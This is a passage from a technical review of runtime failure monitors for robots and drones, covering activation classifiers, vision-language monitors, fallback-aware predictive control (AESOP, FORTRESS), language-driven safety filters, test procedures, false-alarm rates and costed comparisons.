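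Ahmed and colleagues use only named features in the monitor, so the explanations can include only the listed facts. If nobody listed "the glass is transparent", that fact cannot appear in the report.

### Access, updates and harm

These detectors are trained on the successes and failures of the policy they watch, whereas most fine-tuned VLM detectors were trained on data from other robots. For a team with its own VLA, this is the most direct way to give a monitor information about the system's competence. But a team whose robot calls GPT-6 Astra over the internet can't use the method, because it has no access to the model's activations.

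The detector is also tied to one version of the policy. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls this the main trade-off for the early warning, since monitors that work from video can be used with many policies. Retraining the classifier takes minutes, but a detector like SAFE first needs new labelled runs. A progress probe is easier to update because the team can pass the same stored demonstrations through the new version and refit the formula without moving the robot.

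The labels also do not cover harm. If the canteen robot clears away a cup with somebody's hearing aid in it, the training data will count the run as a success because the robot completed the task. A classifier trained on such labels learns to give similar runs a low failure score. A test in which the real robot had to pour coffee beans into a bowl showed a related weakness, even though spilling any counted as a failure. The progress probe's AUROC for single moments was 0.26, far worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill can follow from normal movements and take up little of the image, so the activations may barely change. They do not explain why the probe scored 0.84 on the same task when it had not been trained on that task.

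### Shared blind spots

A monitor that classifies the policy's activations is not an independent check on the policy. If the policy's network produces the same activations for two scenes, the monitor must give them the same score, however well it was trained. A driving policy that mistakes a stop sign on a billboard for a real one might stop with activations much like those of a correct stop. Training the monitor on failures helps only where their activations differ from those of correct behavior.

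Combining several signals from the same policy does not remove this problem. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that needs no failure data. It checks for unusual activations and for successive action plans that contradict each other. A policy that is consistently wrong in a familiar-looking scene could pass both checks.

The usual approach is to add a separate model. RoboMonitor, the Siemens monitor described earlier, uses only the instruction and the camera images, so it does not depend on the policy's activations. With 52 labelled episodes, it tracked the phases of a task better than the tuned baselines did with 100, but this saving in labels did not extend to detecting failures. Ajith and colleagues report that each check takes about 0.2 seconds. In the real-world trials, the robot recovered from 13 of the 15 failures that RoboMonitor detected.

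There is little direct evidence for pairing the two kinds of monitor. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a check for erratic actions with a VLM that judges whether the robot is making progress. The VLM is meant to catch a robot that moves smoothly but does the wrong thing. The results support using a specialised detector for each kind of failure, though Sentinel checks the policy's actions rather than its activations. In the real-robot tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the progress probe did better than the fine-tuned Robometer on the block-stacking task (0.87 against 0.63) and worse on picking a spoon from a stack (0.81 against 0.88). They conclude that the two kinds of signal complement each other, but they did not test them together.

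A separate model may also be less independent of the policy than it looks. It often uses the same cameras, so a smear on the lens affects both models. I-FailSense, one of the fine-tuned detectors, is built on PaliGemma2, a close relative of the model inside π0.5. I-FailSense and π0.5 may therefore have trouble with the same images.

A team can measure the overlap on its own recorded failures. Suppose each monitor misses 20 out of 100. If the misses are unrelated, both monitors will miss about four of the same failures. If they both miss 15, the second monitor catches only five that the first misses, and its false alarms may outweigh that benefit.

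## Connecting the monitor's verdict to planning and control

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late for the machine to act on, or if it calls for something the machine cannot do. A robot arm can usually just stop, but a drone has to land somewhere, and a language model that recommends an empty field cannot determine whether the drone can reach it.

A capability description can list the drone's top speed and how hard it brakes, but whether the drone can reach the field depends on its position and speed at that moment. The controller already does calculations of this kind many times a second, so it can work out which manoeuvres are possible and offer the language model only those.

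### A choice of reachable fallbacks

AESOP, the monitor by Sinha and colleagues whose embedding detector appeared earlier, works this way. When the detector raises an alarm, a slower language model receives a description of the scene and a short list of options, such as landing in a grass field, landing in a parking lot or continuing as planned. The two landings are fallbacks, safe alternatives to the normal task. Each has a recovery region, a set of physical states in which the machine can remain indefinitely, as a drone can after landing in the field. Engineers can define these regions by hand.

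The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Most such controllers compute one trajectory. AESOP's computes one for the normal task and one for each fallback, and makes them share their opening commands. In the simulated drone tests, each step lasted 0.1 seconds, each plan covered 4 seconds, and the researchers assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds:

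| Trajectory | First step | Until 1.5 s | From 1.5 s to 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal task | Same for all three | Continues the task | Continues the task |
| Land in the field | Same for all three | Same for both fallbacks | Heads for the field |
| Land in the parking lot | Same for all three | Same for both fallbacks | Heads for the parking lot |

In symbols, the controller minimises the cost of the normal trajectory subject to three conditions on the fallbacks *i* and *j*:

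- *uⁱ*(*t*) = *u*⁰(*t*)
- *uⁱ*(*t* + *k*) = *uʲ*(*t* + *k*) for *k* = 0, …, *K*
- *xⁱ*(*t* + *T* + 1) lies in recovery region *i*

Here *u* is the command, *x* is the machine's state, and trajectory 0 is the normal task. *K* is the longest time the model takes to answer and *T* is the length of the plan, both in steps. The first condition keeps at least one fallback within reach after every step the drone takes. The second keeps all the listed fallbacks within reach until the model answers.

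In operation, the controller works as follows.

1. In normal flight, it selects fallbacks that the drone can still reach, computes all the trajectories and carries out the first step.
2. When the detector raises an alarm, the controller fixes the list of fallbacks and the language model starts to assess the scene.
3. While it waits, the controller keeps replanning. It shortens both the shared segment and the whole plan by one step each time.
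4. If the model chooses a fallback, the controller drops the others and goes there. If the model chooses to continue, the controller returns to normal flight.

To see the effect of the shared segment, suppose a drone is flying at 2.5 metres per second away from a field 2 metres behind it, and can speed up or slow down by 2.5 metres per second each second. It must be at rest over the field within 4 seconds, and the model takes 1.5 seconds to answer. If the drone flies on at full speed until the answer arrives, it is then 5.75 metres from the field. It needs another second to stop and ends up 7 metres away. In the remaining 1.5 seconds, it can cover only about 1.4 metres and come to rest again.

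If the drone brakes at once, it stops 3.25 metres from the field and hovers for half a second. It can then cover up to 3.9 metres in the remaining 2.5 seconds. AESOP's controller has to find a path like this one, so the drone generally slows down while the model reasons.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that three properties hold if the controller can reach at least one fallback at the start. The machine always satisfies the constraints written into the controller, such as staying within its maximum speed and avoiding known obstacles. It can always reach at least one fallback. And if the model chooses a fallback after an alarm, the machine reaches the corresponding recovery region within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm (4.1 seconds in the simulation) and stays there.

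The proof extends the old plan. After the machine takes one step, the rest of its plan is still valid but one step too short. Since the plan ends in a recovery region, where the machine can always stay, the controller can add one more command that keeps it there. So if a valid plan exists now, one also exists at the next step. During an alarm, the controller shortens the plan, so it doesn't need to add a command.

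The guarantee assumes that the machine moves exactly as the controller's model predicts, which wind or a worn motor could prevent. The model used for the real drone left out ground effect, the extra lift close to a surface, which pushed the drone upward as it tried to land. The guarantee also assumes that the language model answers within *K* steps and that each recovery region is a safe place to stay. The controller can calculate whether the drone will reach a region, but it can't check for hazards there, such as a fire.

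During normal flight, the theorem guarantees only one reachable fallback, so the model might have only two options: take that fallback or continue. In practice, several simple fallbacks remained available.

The theorem does not cover the language model's judgment, and it would hold even if the model picked its answers at random. It also does not cover dangers that the detector misses, because the model runs only after an alarm.

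### How well the model judges

To test the model's judgment, the researchers gave it anomalies from their written air-taxi scenes and asked whether the aircraft should continue or use a fallback. A fighter jet called for a fallback, for example, while a plane on a known flight path did not.

| Model | Dangerous anomalies that led to a fallback | Harmless anomalies that led to a fallback | Accuracy |
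|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 89% | 10% | 90% |

Written reasoning helped both GPT models by making GPT-3.5 less cautious and GPT-4 more cautious. The warehouse scenes were easier, and GPT-4 made no errors on them with or without reasoning.

These scores only measure whether the model chose some fallback, so a landing on a burning roof would have counted as correct. The evidence about which fallback it chooses comes from a few demonstrations with a real drone. When another drone occupied the landing pad, GPT-3.5 chose the alternative pad, and when drones occupied both, it chose to hover in a holding zone. Both choices were right, but two successes don't rule out a very high error rate. Sinha and colleagues call for more analysis of the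 model's choices.

The system also misses a danger if either stage misses it. On the real drone, the researchers set the detector's threshold to catch at least 90% of the anomalies in their calibration data. If GPT-4 then recognised 89% of those as dangerous, about 80% of dangerous scenes would lead to a fallback, compared with about 74% at GPT-3.5's rate of 82%. These estimates are rough because the rates come from different tests.

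### Recovery in 500 simulated flights

A separate test of the controller used 500 simulated flights. In each, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment between 1 and 4 seconds after the start. The drone could fly at up to 1.5 metres per second in each direction and had four recovery regions: two grassy fields, a rooftop and a parking lot.

| Controller | Reached the fallback that the model chose |
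|---|---|
| Plans a fallback only after the answer arrives | 15% |
| Keeps fallbacks reachable but ignores the answer time | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

Having fallbacks ready was therefore of little use unless the controller allowed for the time the model took to answer. In one flight, the controller that ignored this delay had paths to the grassy fields when the model received its question. The drone flew on as normal, and by the time the model chose a field, the controller had switched to paths to the rooftop and the parking lot. The drone could no longer reach the grass and crash-landed.

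The theorem predicts AESOP's 100% when its assumptions hold, as they did in this simulation. The test did not measure whether the model had chosen the right fallback. It was also a little too strict on the other two controllers, since it would have counted a safe landing in a different region as a failure.

### How far the machine travels before the answer

The assumed 1.5 seconds came from published response times for GPT-4 in conversation. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average with Sinha and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second, the average speed in one of the simulated flights, covers 3.75 metres in 1.5 seconds and about 47 metres in 18.9 seconds.

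AESOP would slow the drone down rather than let it fly that far. But the plan has to last longer than the monitor takes to answer, so it would need at least 190 steps of 0.1 seconds instead of 40. A car on a freeway also can't wait in place for 19 seconds the way a hovering drone can.

The real drone used GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds on average to answer. The 90% accuracy, the 1.5-second answer and the real flight therefore came from three different set-ups.

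Newer models can be slower. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, timed three hosted OpenAI models that only had to classify a scene described in text as safe or unsafe. The newer o3-mini and o4-mini took more than five times as long as GPT-4o. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that monitors built on vision-language models run about one check a second and describes this as too slow to prevent fast collisions.

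Checks run faster when they generate little or no text. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) reports that a robot policy replanned 14.7 times a second on its own, but 3.6 times a second when a language model also wrote instructions for it. *Foresight* (2026) measures the speed of a failure detector that uses a world model, and of small classifiers of the kind that take a policy's activations as input.

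| Check | Where it ran | Time | Distance at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, yes or no | Hosted | 3.23 s | 8.1 m |
| o4-mini, yes or no | Hosted | 2.68 s | 6.7 m |
| GPT-4o, yes or no | Hosted | 0.49 s | 1.2 m |
| Policy with written instructions | Workstation GPU | 0.28 s | 0.7 m |
| World-model failure detector | Server GPU | 0.18 s | 0.5 m |
| Classifier of activations | Server GPU | 0.0001–0.0002 s | Under 1 mm |

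The classifier's time excludes the policy's own computation, which has to run anyway. SEAL, which compares a policy's actions with its written plan, falls in the middle of this range. Wu and colleagues report 0.35 seconds for ten candidate action sequences, compared with about 0.52 seconds in earlier work.

The times in the table all come from computers too large for a drone to carry, so the same models may run more slowly on board. The best guide is the 0.32 seconds that the drone's computer needed to embed one scene with Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters. A model of that size would need roughly as long just to process the prompt. It then has to read all its weights from memory to write each token. If the weights take up 3.5 gigabytes (4 bits each) and the memory supplies 200 gigabytes a second, the model can write at most 57 tokens a second. An answer of 100 tokens would take about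 2 seconds, including the time to process the prompt, or 5 metres of flight. This estimate is optimistic, and a team should replace it with measurements on its own machine.

### Late answers and outdated ones

The average answer time is not enough to set *K*, because the guarantee fails whenever an answer takes longer than *K*. Sinha and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 500 queries and set *K* to 4.3 seconds, the time within which 95% of the answers arrived. None was late in their flights, but at that setting one answer in twenty would be. After 14 alarms, the chance of at least one late answer is

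1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

A larger *K* makes late answers rarer, but the machine must keep its fallbacks reachable for longer while it waits. It still needs a rule for a missed deadline, which AESOP lacks. The simplest rule is to name a default fallback in advance and go there if no answer has arrived by the deadline. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) recommends fixed limits on time and tokens, with a switch to a simpler policy or a smaller model when the main model nears them.

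The machine may not need the model's complete answer. In *SafeInferCom* (2026), a program extracts candidate plans from a model's unfinished reasoning, tests each with a formal verifier, and stops the model once it finds a valid plan. This suits tasks with an exact specification. It is harder to verify whether a strange object is dangerous, so a monitor might have to use a strict word limit instead.

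An answer that arrives on time can still be out of date. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) points out that a manoeuvre that was safe when the model began to reason may be unsafe when it finishes. This applies to AESOP, whose language model judges the scene as it was at the moment of the alarm. The controller keeps the field reachable, but somebody may walk onto it in the next four seconds. A fast check of the landing area just before the drone commits to it would reduce this risk.

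False alarms also delay the drone. If the detector flags 5% of ordinary scenes at random and checks ten scenes a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. If the drone waits several seconds after each one, it will hardly ever fly normally. In practice, alarms tend to come in clusters, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but the detector still needs a false-alarm rate much lower than 5%.

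Sinha and colleagues suggest that the detector could learn from the slower model's verdicts, so that a harmless keyboard triggers only one alarm. But a single wrong verdict could then suppress later alarms about a real hazard, so a person should review what the detector learns.

### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm

AESOP needs recovery regions defined in advance. This works for a drone with a few known landing sites but not for one that enters an unfamiliar part of a city. FORTRESS (Ganai et al.) looks for landing sites while the drone flies. It does the slow reasoning during normal operation and stores the results.

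1. An engineer describes a general strategy, such as landing on "empty, horizontal building roofs". A vision-language model, Molmo, marks matching points in the camera image, and depth data turns them into positions. This took 5.8 seconds in the drone tests.
2. Another model lists the kinds of danger to expect in this setting, such as "near human" or "high temperature". Gemini 2.0 Flash took 3.7 seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15.7.
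3. An embedding model converts the dangers and a store of safe scene descriptions into vectors. A program then sets a threshold for each danger, which took 4 to 5 seconds.
4. After an alarm, a program compares the objects around each point with the list of dangers, which takes 0.011 seconds. A planner then searches for a path to a stored landing site, which takes 1.28 seconds on average.

The comparison in step 4 works in the opposite direction from AESOP's detector, which measures how far a scene is from safe ones. FORTRESS measures how close it is to a named danger *φ*:

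*θ* = Δ − (1 − cos(*e*, *e*_φ)).

Here *e* is the embedding of the objects near a point, *e*_φ is the embedding of the danger, and Δ is the threshold. The point counts as unsafe if *θ* is above zero. The program sets Δ so that a chosen share of the safe descriptions, such as 95%, fall outside it.

On ANYmal, a four-legged robot in a room under construction, this method classified a person and a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as a possible worker injury. The safe data contained no example of such an accident.

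The planner looks for the path whose most dangerous point is the least dangerous, counting collision as a danger. If even that path enters an unsafe area, the planner tries another landing site. It can also record the danger that ruled out each site, which would help an operator understand the decision.

The researchers tested how well several models could tell safe descriptions from unsafe ones. The table shows balanced accuracy.

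| Method | Boat, written scenes | Car, written scenes | ANYmal, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Ganai and colleagues conclude that FORTRESS is more accurate than prompting a reasoning model. This is true when FORTRESS uses the best embedding model for each test, but that model differs from test to test, and a team has to choose one before it knows the results. Averaged over the three tests, FORTRESS with Voyage AI's model scored 0.86 and o3-mini scored 0.84, which is nearly the same. The clear advantage of FORTRESS is speed, since o3-mini took about 300 times as long to answer.

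Naming specific dangers was essential. Replacing the list of about ten dangers with the single word "Safe" lowered balanced accuracy to between 0.50 and 0.63. In a separate test with lists of up to 50 dangers, results generally improved as the lists grew longer, then levelled off.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and followed a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of cases. In the rest, every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner adapted from AESOP did worse because it avoided collisions but not other dangers, and its paths led to places such as a rooftop party. The comparison is weak because AESOP assumes that landing sites are safe. A real drone also landed on a garden roof and avoided roofs with a fire, a construction site and parked vehicles, but this was a single demonstration.

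FORTRESS has a theorem too. It guarantees that the machine will stay out of the unsafe areas and reach its goal if it never strays more than a known distance *η* from the planned path. The planner has to keep an extra margin *η′*, larger than *η*, around every danger. It also has to place the points of the path close together, because a straight line between two safe points can cut across the edge of an unsafe area. The gap between points must be smaller than both

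*ρ* − *η* and 2√((*η′* − *η*)² + 2(*l* + *η*)(*η′* − *η*)),

where *ρ* is the radius of the goal area and *l* is the smallest distance that the machine must keep from any danger. The drone tests used a goal radius of 0.5 metres and a smallest distance of 0.1. If the drone strayed by up to 0.1 metres and the planner added 0.2, the limits would be 0.40 and 0.45 metres. The points were actually 0.1 metres apart, well within both.

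This proof assumes that the planner finds a path and that FORTRESS has identified every unsafe area correctly, although its best balanced accuracy on the ANYmal data was 0.90. Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS does nothing in normal flight to keep a landing site within reach. At 2.5 metres per second, the drone travels another 3.2 metres while the planner works. AESOP's controller might keep FORTRESS's landing sites within reach, but neither team tested that combination.

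The unsafe areas have a fixed size, and the stored sites do not move. The system can replan when an object moves, as it did in a simple simulation with a falling skydiver, but it can't yet use a moving goal such as a gap in traffic.

### Turning a warning into a constraint

A fallback usually ends the task, and often a milder response would do. If a child stands near the canteen robot's table, the robot could move more slowly on that side. A safety filter makes this possible. It sits between the planner and the motors and changes only the commands that would break a rule. A language model can add such rules while the machine is running.

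*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version for wheeled robots. A person gives an instruction such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model draws a box around that area in the camera image, and a program projects the box onto the floor. Reachability analysis then finds every state from which the robot could no longer avoid the area. The filter takes over before the robot enters such a state.

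In simulation and on a real robot, this was the only one of four methods that both avoided the walls and followed the spoken rules. The calculation allows for disturbances up to a stated size, so it is more robust than AESOP's exact model of motion. But the filter took 3 seconds to update in one test. When the instruction came too late, the robot entered the forbidden area, and the filter could only steer it out as quickly as possible.

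The guarantee covers the area that the vision-language model marked, which may not be the one the person meant. When the instruction used the term "exercise station", the model marked about four times the correct area. When it listed the floor mat and weights instead, the marked area was only 83% of the correct size. Marking too little is more dangerous because the filter leaves the rest unprotected. Santos and colleagues did not calibrate the model's output and list calibration as future work.

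A later system handles more kinds of rule. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, had GPT-4o translate each instruction into a form with five fields: the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep, and limits on speed and turning. The prompt described the robot's capabilities. For "be extra careful near stairs", the robot broke the rule only if it was both too close to the stairs and moving too fast.

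The filter simulates many possible sequences of commands and calculates

*V* = max over sequences of (min over time of *l*(*x*)),

where *l*(*x*) is the margin by which the robot obeys all its rules in state *x*. *V* is therefore the smallest margin in the best sequence it can find. The simpler of two versions lets the planner's command through if the predicted margin stays large enough and otherwise uses the safest sequence. It takes 2 milliseconds. The other looks for the safe command closest to the planner's, which gives smoother motion and takes 10 milliseconds.

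| Type of rule | Trials | Obeyed the spoken rule | Also reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not go under an object | 25 | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a set distance | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Slow down near an object | 30 | 93% | 90% |
| Several rules at once | 15 | 93% | 73% |
| Vague warning | 10 | 100% | 60% |

Most failures were timeouts, in which the robot stopped or hesitated because the forbidden area was too large or the filter kept overriding the planner. The robot committed no violations in ten trials with vague warnings, but a sample that small does not rule out a true violation rate of 26%. The simulation also gave the robot noise-free sensors and its exact position.

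GPT-4o translated the instruction correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Asking is good behaviour when a person is present, but an unattended robot needs a cautious default while it waits for a reply.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their filter does not formally guarantee lasting safety. It checks only a short way ahead and tests a random sample of commands, so it can miss a safe option or lead the robot into a state with no safe options. They argue that this matters little in practice because the robot can stop within a few steps. Their argument is reasonable for an indoor robot limited to 1.5 metres per second, but not for a fast drone or a car.

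In both studies, a person noticed the danger and worded the rule. If a monitor's language model did this instead, the filter would enforce the model's mistaken rules as strictly as its correct ones. Translating rules accurately would not be enough, because the model would first have to notice the danger and choose a suitable rule. Neither study tested whether a model can do this.

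## Testing the monitor, costing the methods and choosing between them

A fallback planner or safety filter acts on the monitor's verdict even when that verdict is wrong, so a team needs to measure the monitor's errors before connecting it to the controller. Published error rates are a poor substitute because they come from other machines, and often from models that are several generations old.

### A test procedure

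1. Record the versions of the machine's software, the monitor's model and the capability description. Decide in advance which error rates would be acceptable.
2. Run the current version of the machine and collect its failures, along with ordinary runs from the same weeks. Keep these recordings out of the monitor's prompt, store and training data. Failures of earlier versions belong in a separate set, because an update may have fixed some of them.
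3. Run the monitor on the recordings with the delay it would have in operation. Count a failure as caught only if the alarm leaves the machine enough time to respond.
4. Give the same recordings to simpler monitors, such as a timer, random alarms and the same model without the capability description. If one of them does as well, use it.
5. Change the described system and shuffle the input, as explained below.
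6. Let the monitor act on the machine, first in simulation, and count how many failures end in a successful recovery.

The second step is hard for a team with few failures. The canteen team has 14 failures with clear glasses and may need them all for the description. It can collect more by running the monitor for a few weeks with its alarms logged but not allowed to stop the robot. This is also the most reliable way to measure false alarms, because once an alarm stops the robot, nobody can tell whether the robot would have failed.

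The test set for RoboMonitor is a useful example to follow. Ajith and colleagues combined ordinary runs, runs in which the policy failed and runs in which a person controlling the robot made errors, and they included several controller speeds. Varying the speed makes it harder for a monitor to do well just by learning how long each phase usually takes. Results for the human errors should be reported separately, since the policy may never make those errors.

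The last step can give a worse figure than the third. For example, RoboMonitor's 15 detections on the real robot led to only 13 recoveries.

Real hardware also needs protection during tests. Leet and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which a policy based on GPT-6 Astra damaged the hardware and testing had to stop. Their own software passes every action through "guards", small programs that can change or reject it. A team that tests a monitor this way should count a blocked dangerous action as a failure of the machine. Otherwise, the monitor's correct warning would count as a false alarm.

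Such tests are quick enough to repeat. Leet and colleagues set up each of their benchmarks and ran a first model in under two days, and each further model took 3 to 8 hours. The skill tests used 80 trials per model, which works out to about two to six minutes a trial.

### Changing the system while the scene stays the same

A monitor can score well on held-out failures without using the capability description if most of those failures can be predicted from general knowledge. To check whether the monitor uses the description, the team can extend the earlier payload test to other capabilities. The verdict should change only where the changed capability matters.

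As a simple example, the table shows the right verdicts for the simulated car from the 2023 study and for two altered descriptions of it.

| Scene | Stops for every detected stop sign | Checks each sign against a map first | Stops for every detected stop sign, larger battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Real stop sign at a junction | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
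| Truck carrying traffic lights | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Only one verdict should change across the three columns. A monitor that raises an alarm at the billboard in all three is relying on general knowledge. One that drops its alarm about the truck because the car now has a map is wrongly treating the map as a safeguard against the truck.

With enough pairs of descriptions, the team can calculate a score:

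grounding score = share of verdicts that change correctly after a relevant edit − share that change after an irrelevant edit.

Suppose that 40 of 50 verdicts (80%) change correctly after relevant edits and 5 of 50 (10%) change after irrelevant ones. The score is the difference, 70 percentage points. A monitor that ignores the description scores zero. The subtraction is necessary so that a monitor that reacts to every edit, relevant or not, also scores close to zero.

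Other kinds of monitor need a different version of the test. If the monitor assesses planned actions, the team keeps the scene and changes the plan, for instance from reaching for a cup to reaching for the clear glass beside it. A fine-tuned monitor or an activation classifier has no description to edit, so the team can instead run two versions of the machine on the same simulated scenes. It then checks that the monitor built for each version gives the right result on the scenes where only one version fails.

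A high score shows that the monitor uses its information about the machine, but only trials of the machine can establish whether that information is correct.

### Shuffling the input

The shuffling test described earlier needs a control, because a hosted model can give different answers to identical prompts. A team can present each of 200 scenes in five random orders, then five times in the same order, and count the scenes whose verdict changes within each set of five. The difference between the two counts is the effect of order.

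Verdicts can also flicker from one moment to the next. Ajith and colleagues measured how often a monitor's estimate of the task phase changed between neighbouring observations when the true phase had not. The rate was 17.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 2 with worked examples in its prompt and 3.2% for RoboMonitor trained on 100 labelled episodes. A team can count flickering alarms in the same way, since they may make a controller start and stop repeatedly even if the monitor is accurate on average.

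### Errors per hour

A false positive rate per frame sounds much smaller than the same rate per hour. At the two checks a second that Elhafsi and colleagues used, an hour of harmless driving would produce the following:

| False positive rate | Source of the rate | Frames flagged per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2023 monitor with the object detector's descriptions | 1,584 |
| 8% | Same monitor with perfect descriptions | 576 |
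| 5% | Rate to which the researchers tuned their two comparison detectors | 360 |

The researchers set the comparison detectors' thresholds on the ordinary driving episodes, but the false positive rate rose above 5% on harmless frames from the other episodes. It was 9% for the detector that estimates uncertainty and 37% for the one that compares visual features. At 37%, the detector would flag 2,664 frames an hour. A team should therefore measure false alarms on days and routes that it did not use to set the threshold.

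If a harmless billboard stays in view for ten seconds and the monitor flags all 20 frames, the operator experiences one long alarm. It makes sense to merge flagged frames that are less than, say, five seconds apart into one alarm, and to report the counts of both flagged frames and alarms. Requiring two consecutive flagged frames before raising an alarm would cut a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.25% if errors in neighbouring frames were independent. But the frames are only half a second apart and look nearly the same, so the real reduction will be much smaller.

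The rarer the hazard, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. If a share *π* of cases are hazardous, and the monitor has a true positive rate *r* and a false positive rate *f*, then

share of alarms that are real = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

For a monitor that catches 90% of hazards:

| Hazardous cases | Real alarms if *f* = 5% | Real alarms if *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 99% |
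| 1 in 100 | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% |

In many test sets, a third or a half of the cases are hazards, so a monitor can look precise in the test even if almost all its alarms are false in operation, where hazards are rarer. The team should use its own machine's hazard rate in the formula.

By the calculation used earlier for robot trials, a monitor that catches all 50 anomalies in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 6%. Similarly, if no false alarm occurs in *T* hours, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*T* an hour, so 30 hours without one can't rule out a rate of one every ten hours.

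### Comparing the methods

The table compares the main methods. The engineering times are rough estimates for a team that already logs its machine's runs, and they match the costing below. The other figures come from the experiments described earlier or from the hardware that Ajith and colleagues list.

| | Description in the prompt | Comparison with past operation | Fine-tuned monitor | Planned actions and a world model | Classifier of the policy's activations |
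|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Trials behind the capability description | Logs of checked successes | 52–100 episodes labelled throughout (RoboMonitor) | 350 recordings per task, plus written descriptions (FOREWARN) | About 250–800 runs labelled success or failure, or 300 successes for a progress probe |
| Engineering time (estimate) | 1 week | 1–2 weeks | 5 weeks | 11 weeks | 2 weeks |
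| Training compute | None | One pass over the logs | Four GPUs, plus eight H100s for RoboMonitor's first stage | Training for two models | Usually under a minute |
| Delay per check | 0.5–19 s | 0.03–0.32 s | About 0.2 s | 3.7 s | Under 1 ms |
| Access needed | Camera images | Camera images and logs | Camera images and labelled runs | Plans before the machine carries them out | The policy's activations |
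| After an update | Revise the text | Recheck stored scenes | Retest and perhaps retrain | Recheck predictions | Refit |
| Ease of checking | High: people can read and edit it | Medium: people can inspect the closest scenes | Low: only tests reveal what it has learned | Medium: people can compare predictions with outcomes | Low, unless the features have names |

A controller that keeps fallbacks within reach can work with any of these methods, but it requires an accurate model of how the machine moves and someone who can write predictive control software. For a machine that can't simply stop, building this controller is probably a larger job than building the monitor.

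### A costed example

Ajith and colleagues list their GPUs but not their training time or cost, and Sinha and colleagues give response times without prices. The cost estimate below for ten canteen robots therefore relies on assumptions. Its dollar figures are round numbers chosen for illustration, and a team should replace them with current quotes.

- Each robot works 8 hours a day, 300 days a year, and makes 50 pick-ups an hour. The fleet works 24,000 hours and makes 1.2 million pick-ups a year.
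- Staff time costs $80 an hour. A trial takes five minutes, which is within the range that follows from Leet and colleagues' figures.
- A hosted model charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Each check uses 2,000 input tokens, including the image, and 100 output tokens, so it costs half a cent.
- A rented GPU costs $3 an hour, and one training run uses four GPUs for a day ($288). The team needs five runs at the start and one after each update.
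- A workstation GPU costs $10,000 and lasts four years.
- The robots receive four software updates a year.

All the methods need a capability description, or at least the trials it is based on. Running the 439 trials for the example description takes about 37 hours and writing the description takes another 23, for a total of $4,800. Each update takes 15 hours to repeat 120 trials and revise the text, and updates add $4,800 over the year.

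Each method then adds its own costs:

| Method | Set-up | Four updates | Training | Running | First year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, one check per pick-up | $3,200 (40 hours) | $1,600 (20 hours) | – | $6,000 | $10,800 |
| Prompt, two checks a second | $3,200 (40 hours) | $1,600 (20 hours) | – | $864,000 | $868,800 |
| Comparison with past operation | $4,800 (60 hours) | $4,800 (60 hours) | – | – | $9,600 |
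| Fine-tuned monitor | $16,000 (200 hours) | $9,600 (120 hours) | $2,600 | $10,000 | $38,200 |
| World model | $34,400 (430 hours) | $6,400 (80 hours) | $2,600 | $2,500 | $45,900 |
| Classifier of activations | $6,400 (80 hours) | $8,000 (100 hours) | – | – | $14,400 |

The hours are also assumptions. They include half an hour to label each of 100 episodes for fine-tuning, and 245 new runs for the classifier at the start and after every update. The tuned monitor needs four workstation GPUs because ten robots, each checked twice a second, require 20 checks a second, and one GPU can handle five a second at 0.2 seconds per check. The embedding model and the classifier run on computers that the robots already have.

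The biggest difference in the table comes from how often the monitor runs. Two checks a second cost 144 times as much as one check per pick-up, with the same model and prompt. Caching the unchanged part of the prompt would lower the fee, and so would a cheap first stage that filters frames. If an embedding detector sent only 5% of frames to the language model, the fee would fall from $864,000 to $43,200.

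Training compute adds little to the total cost at this scale. It accounts for about 7% of the tuned monitor's first-year cost, while staff time accounts for two thirds.

The table leaves out the cost of false alarms, which can exceed everything in it. Suppose 4% of pick-ups fail and someone spends a minute on each alarm. Each percentage point added to the false positive rate then means 11,520 more false alarms a year, which cost $15,360. That is more than the first-year cost of prompting once per pick-up, so a more expensive monitor would be worth paying for if it lowered the false positive rate by a few points.

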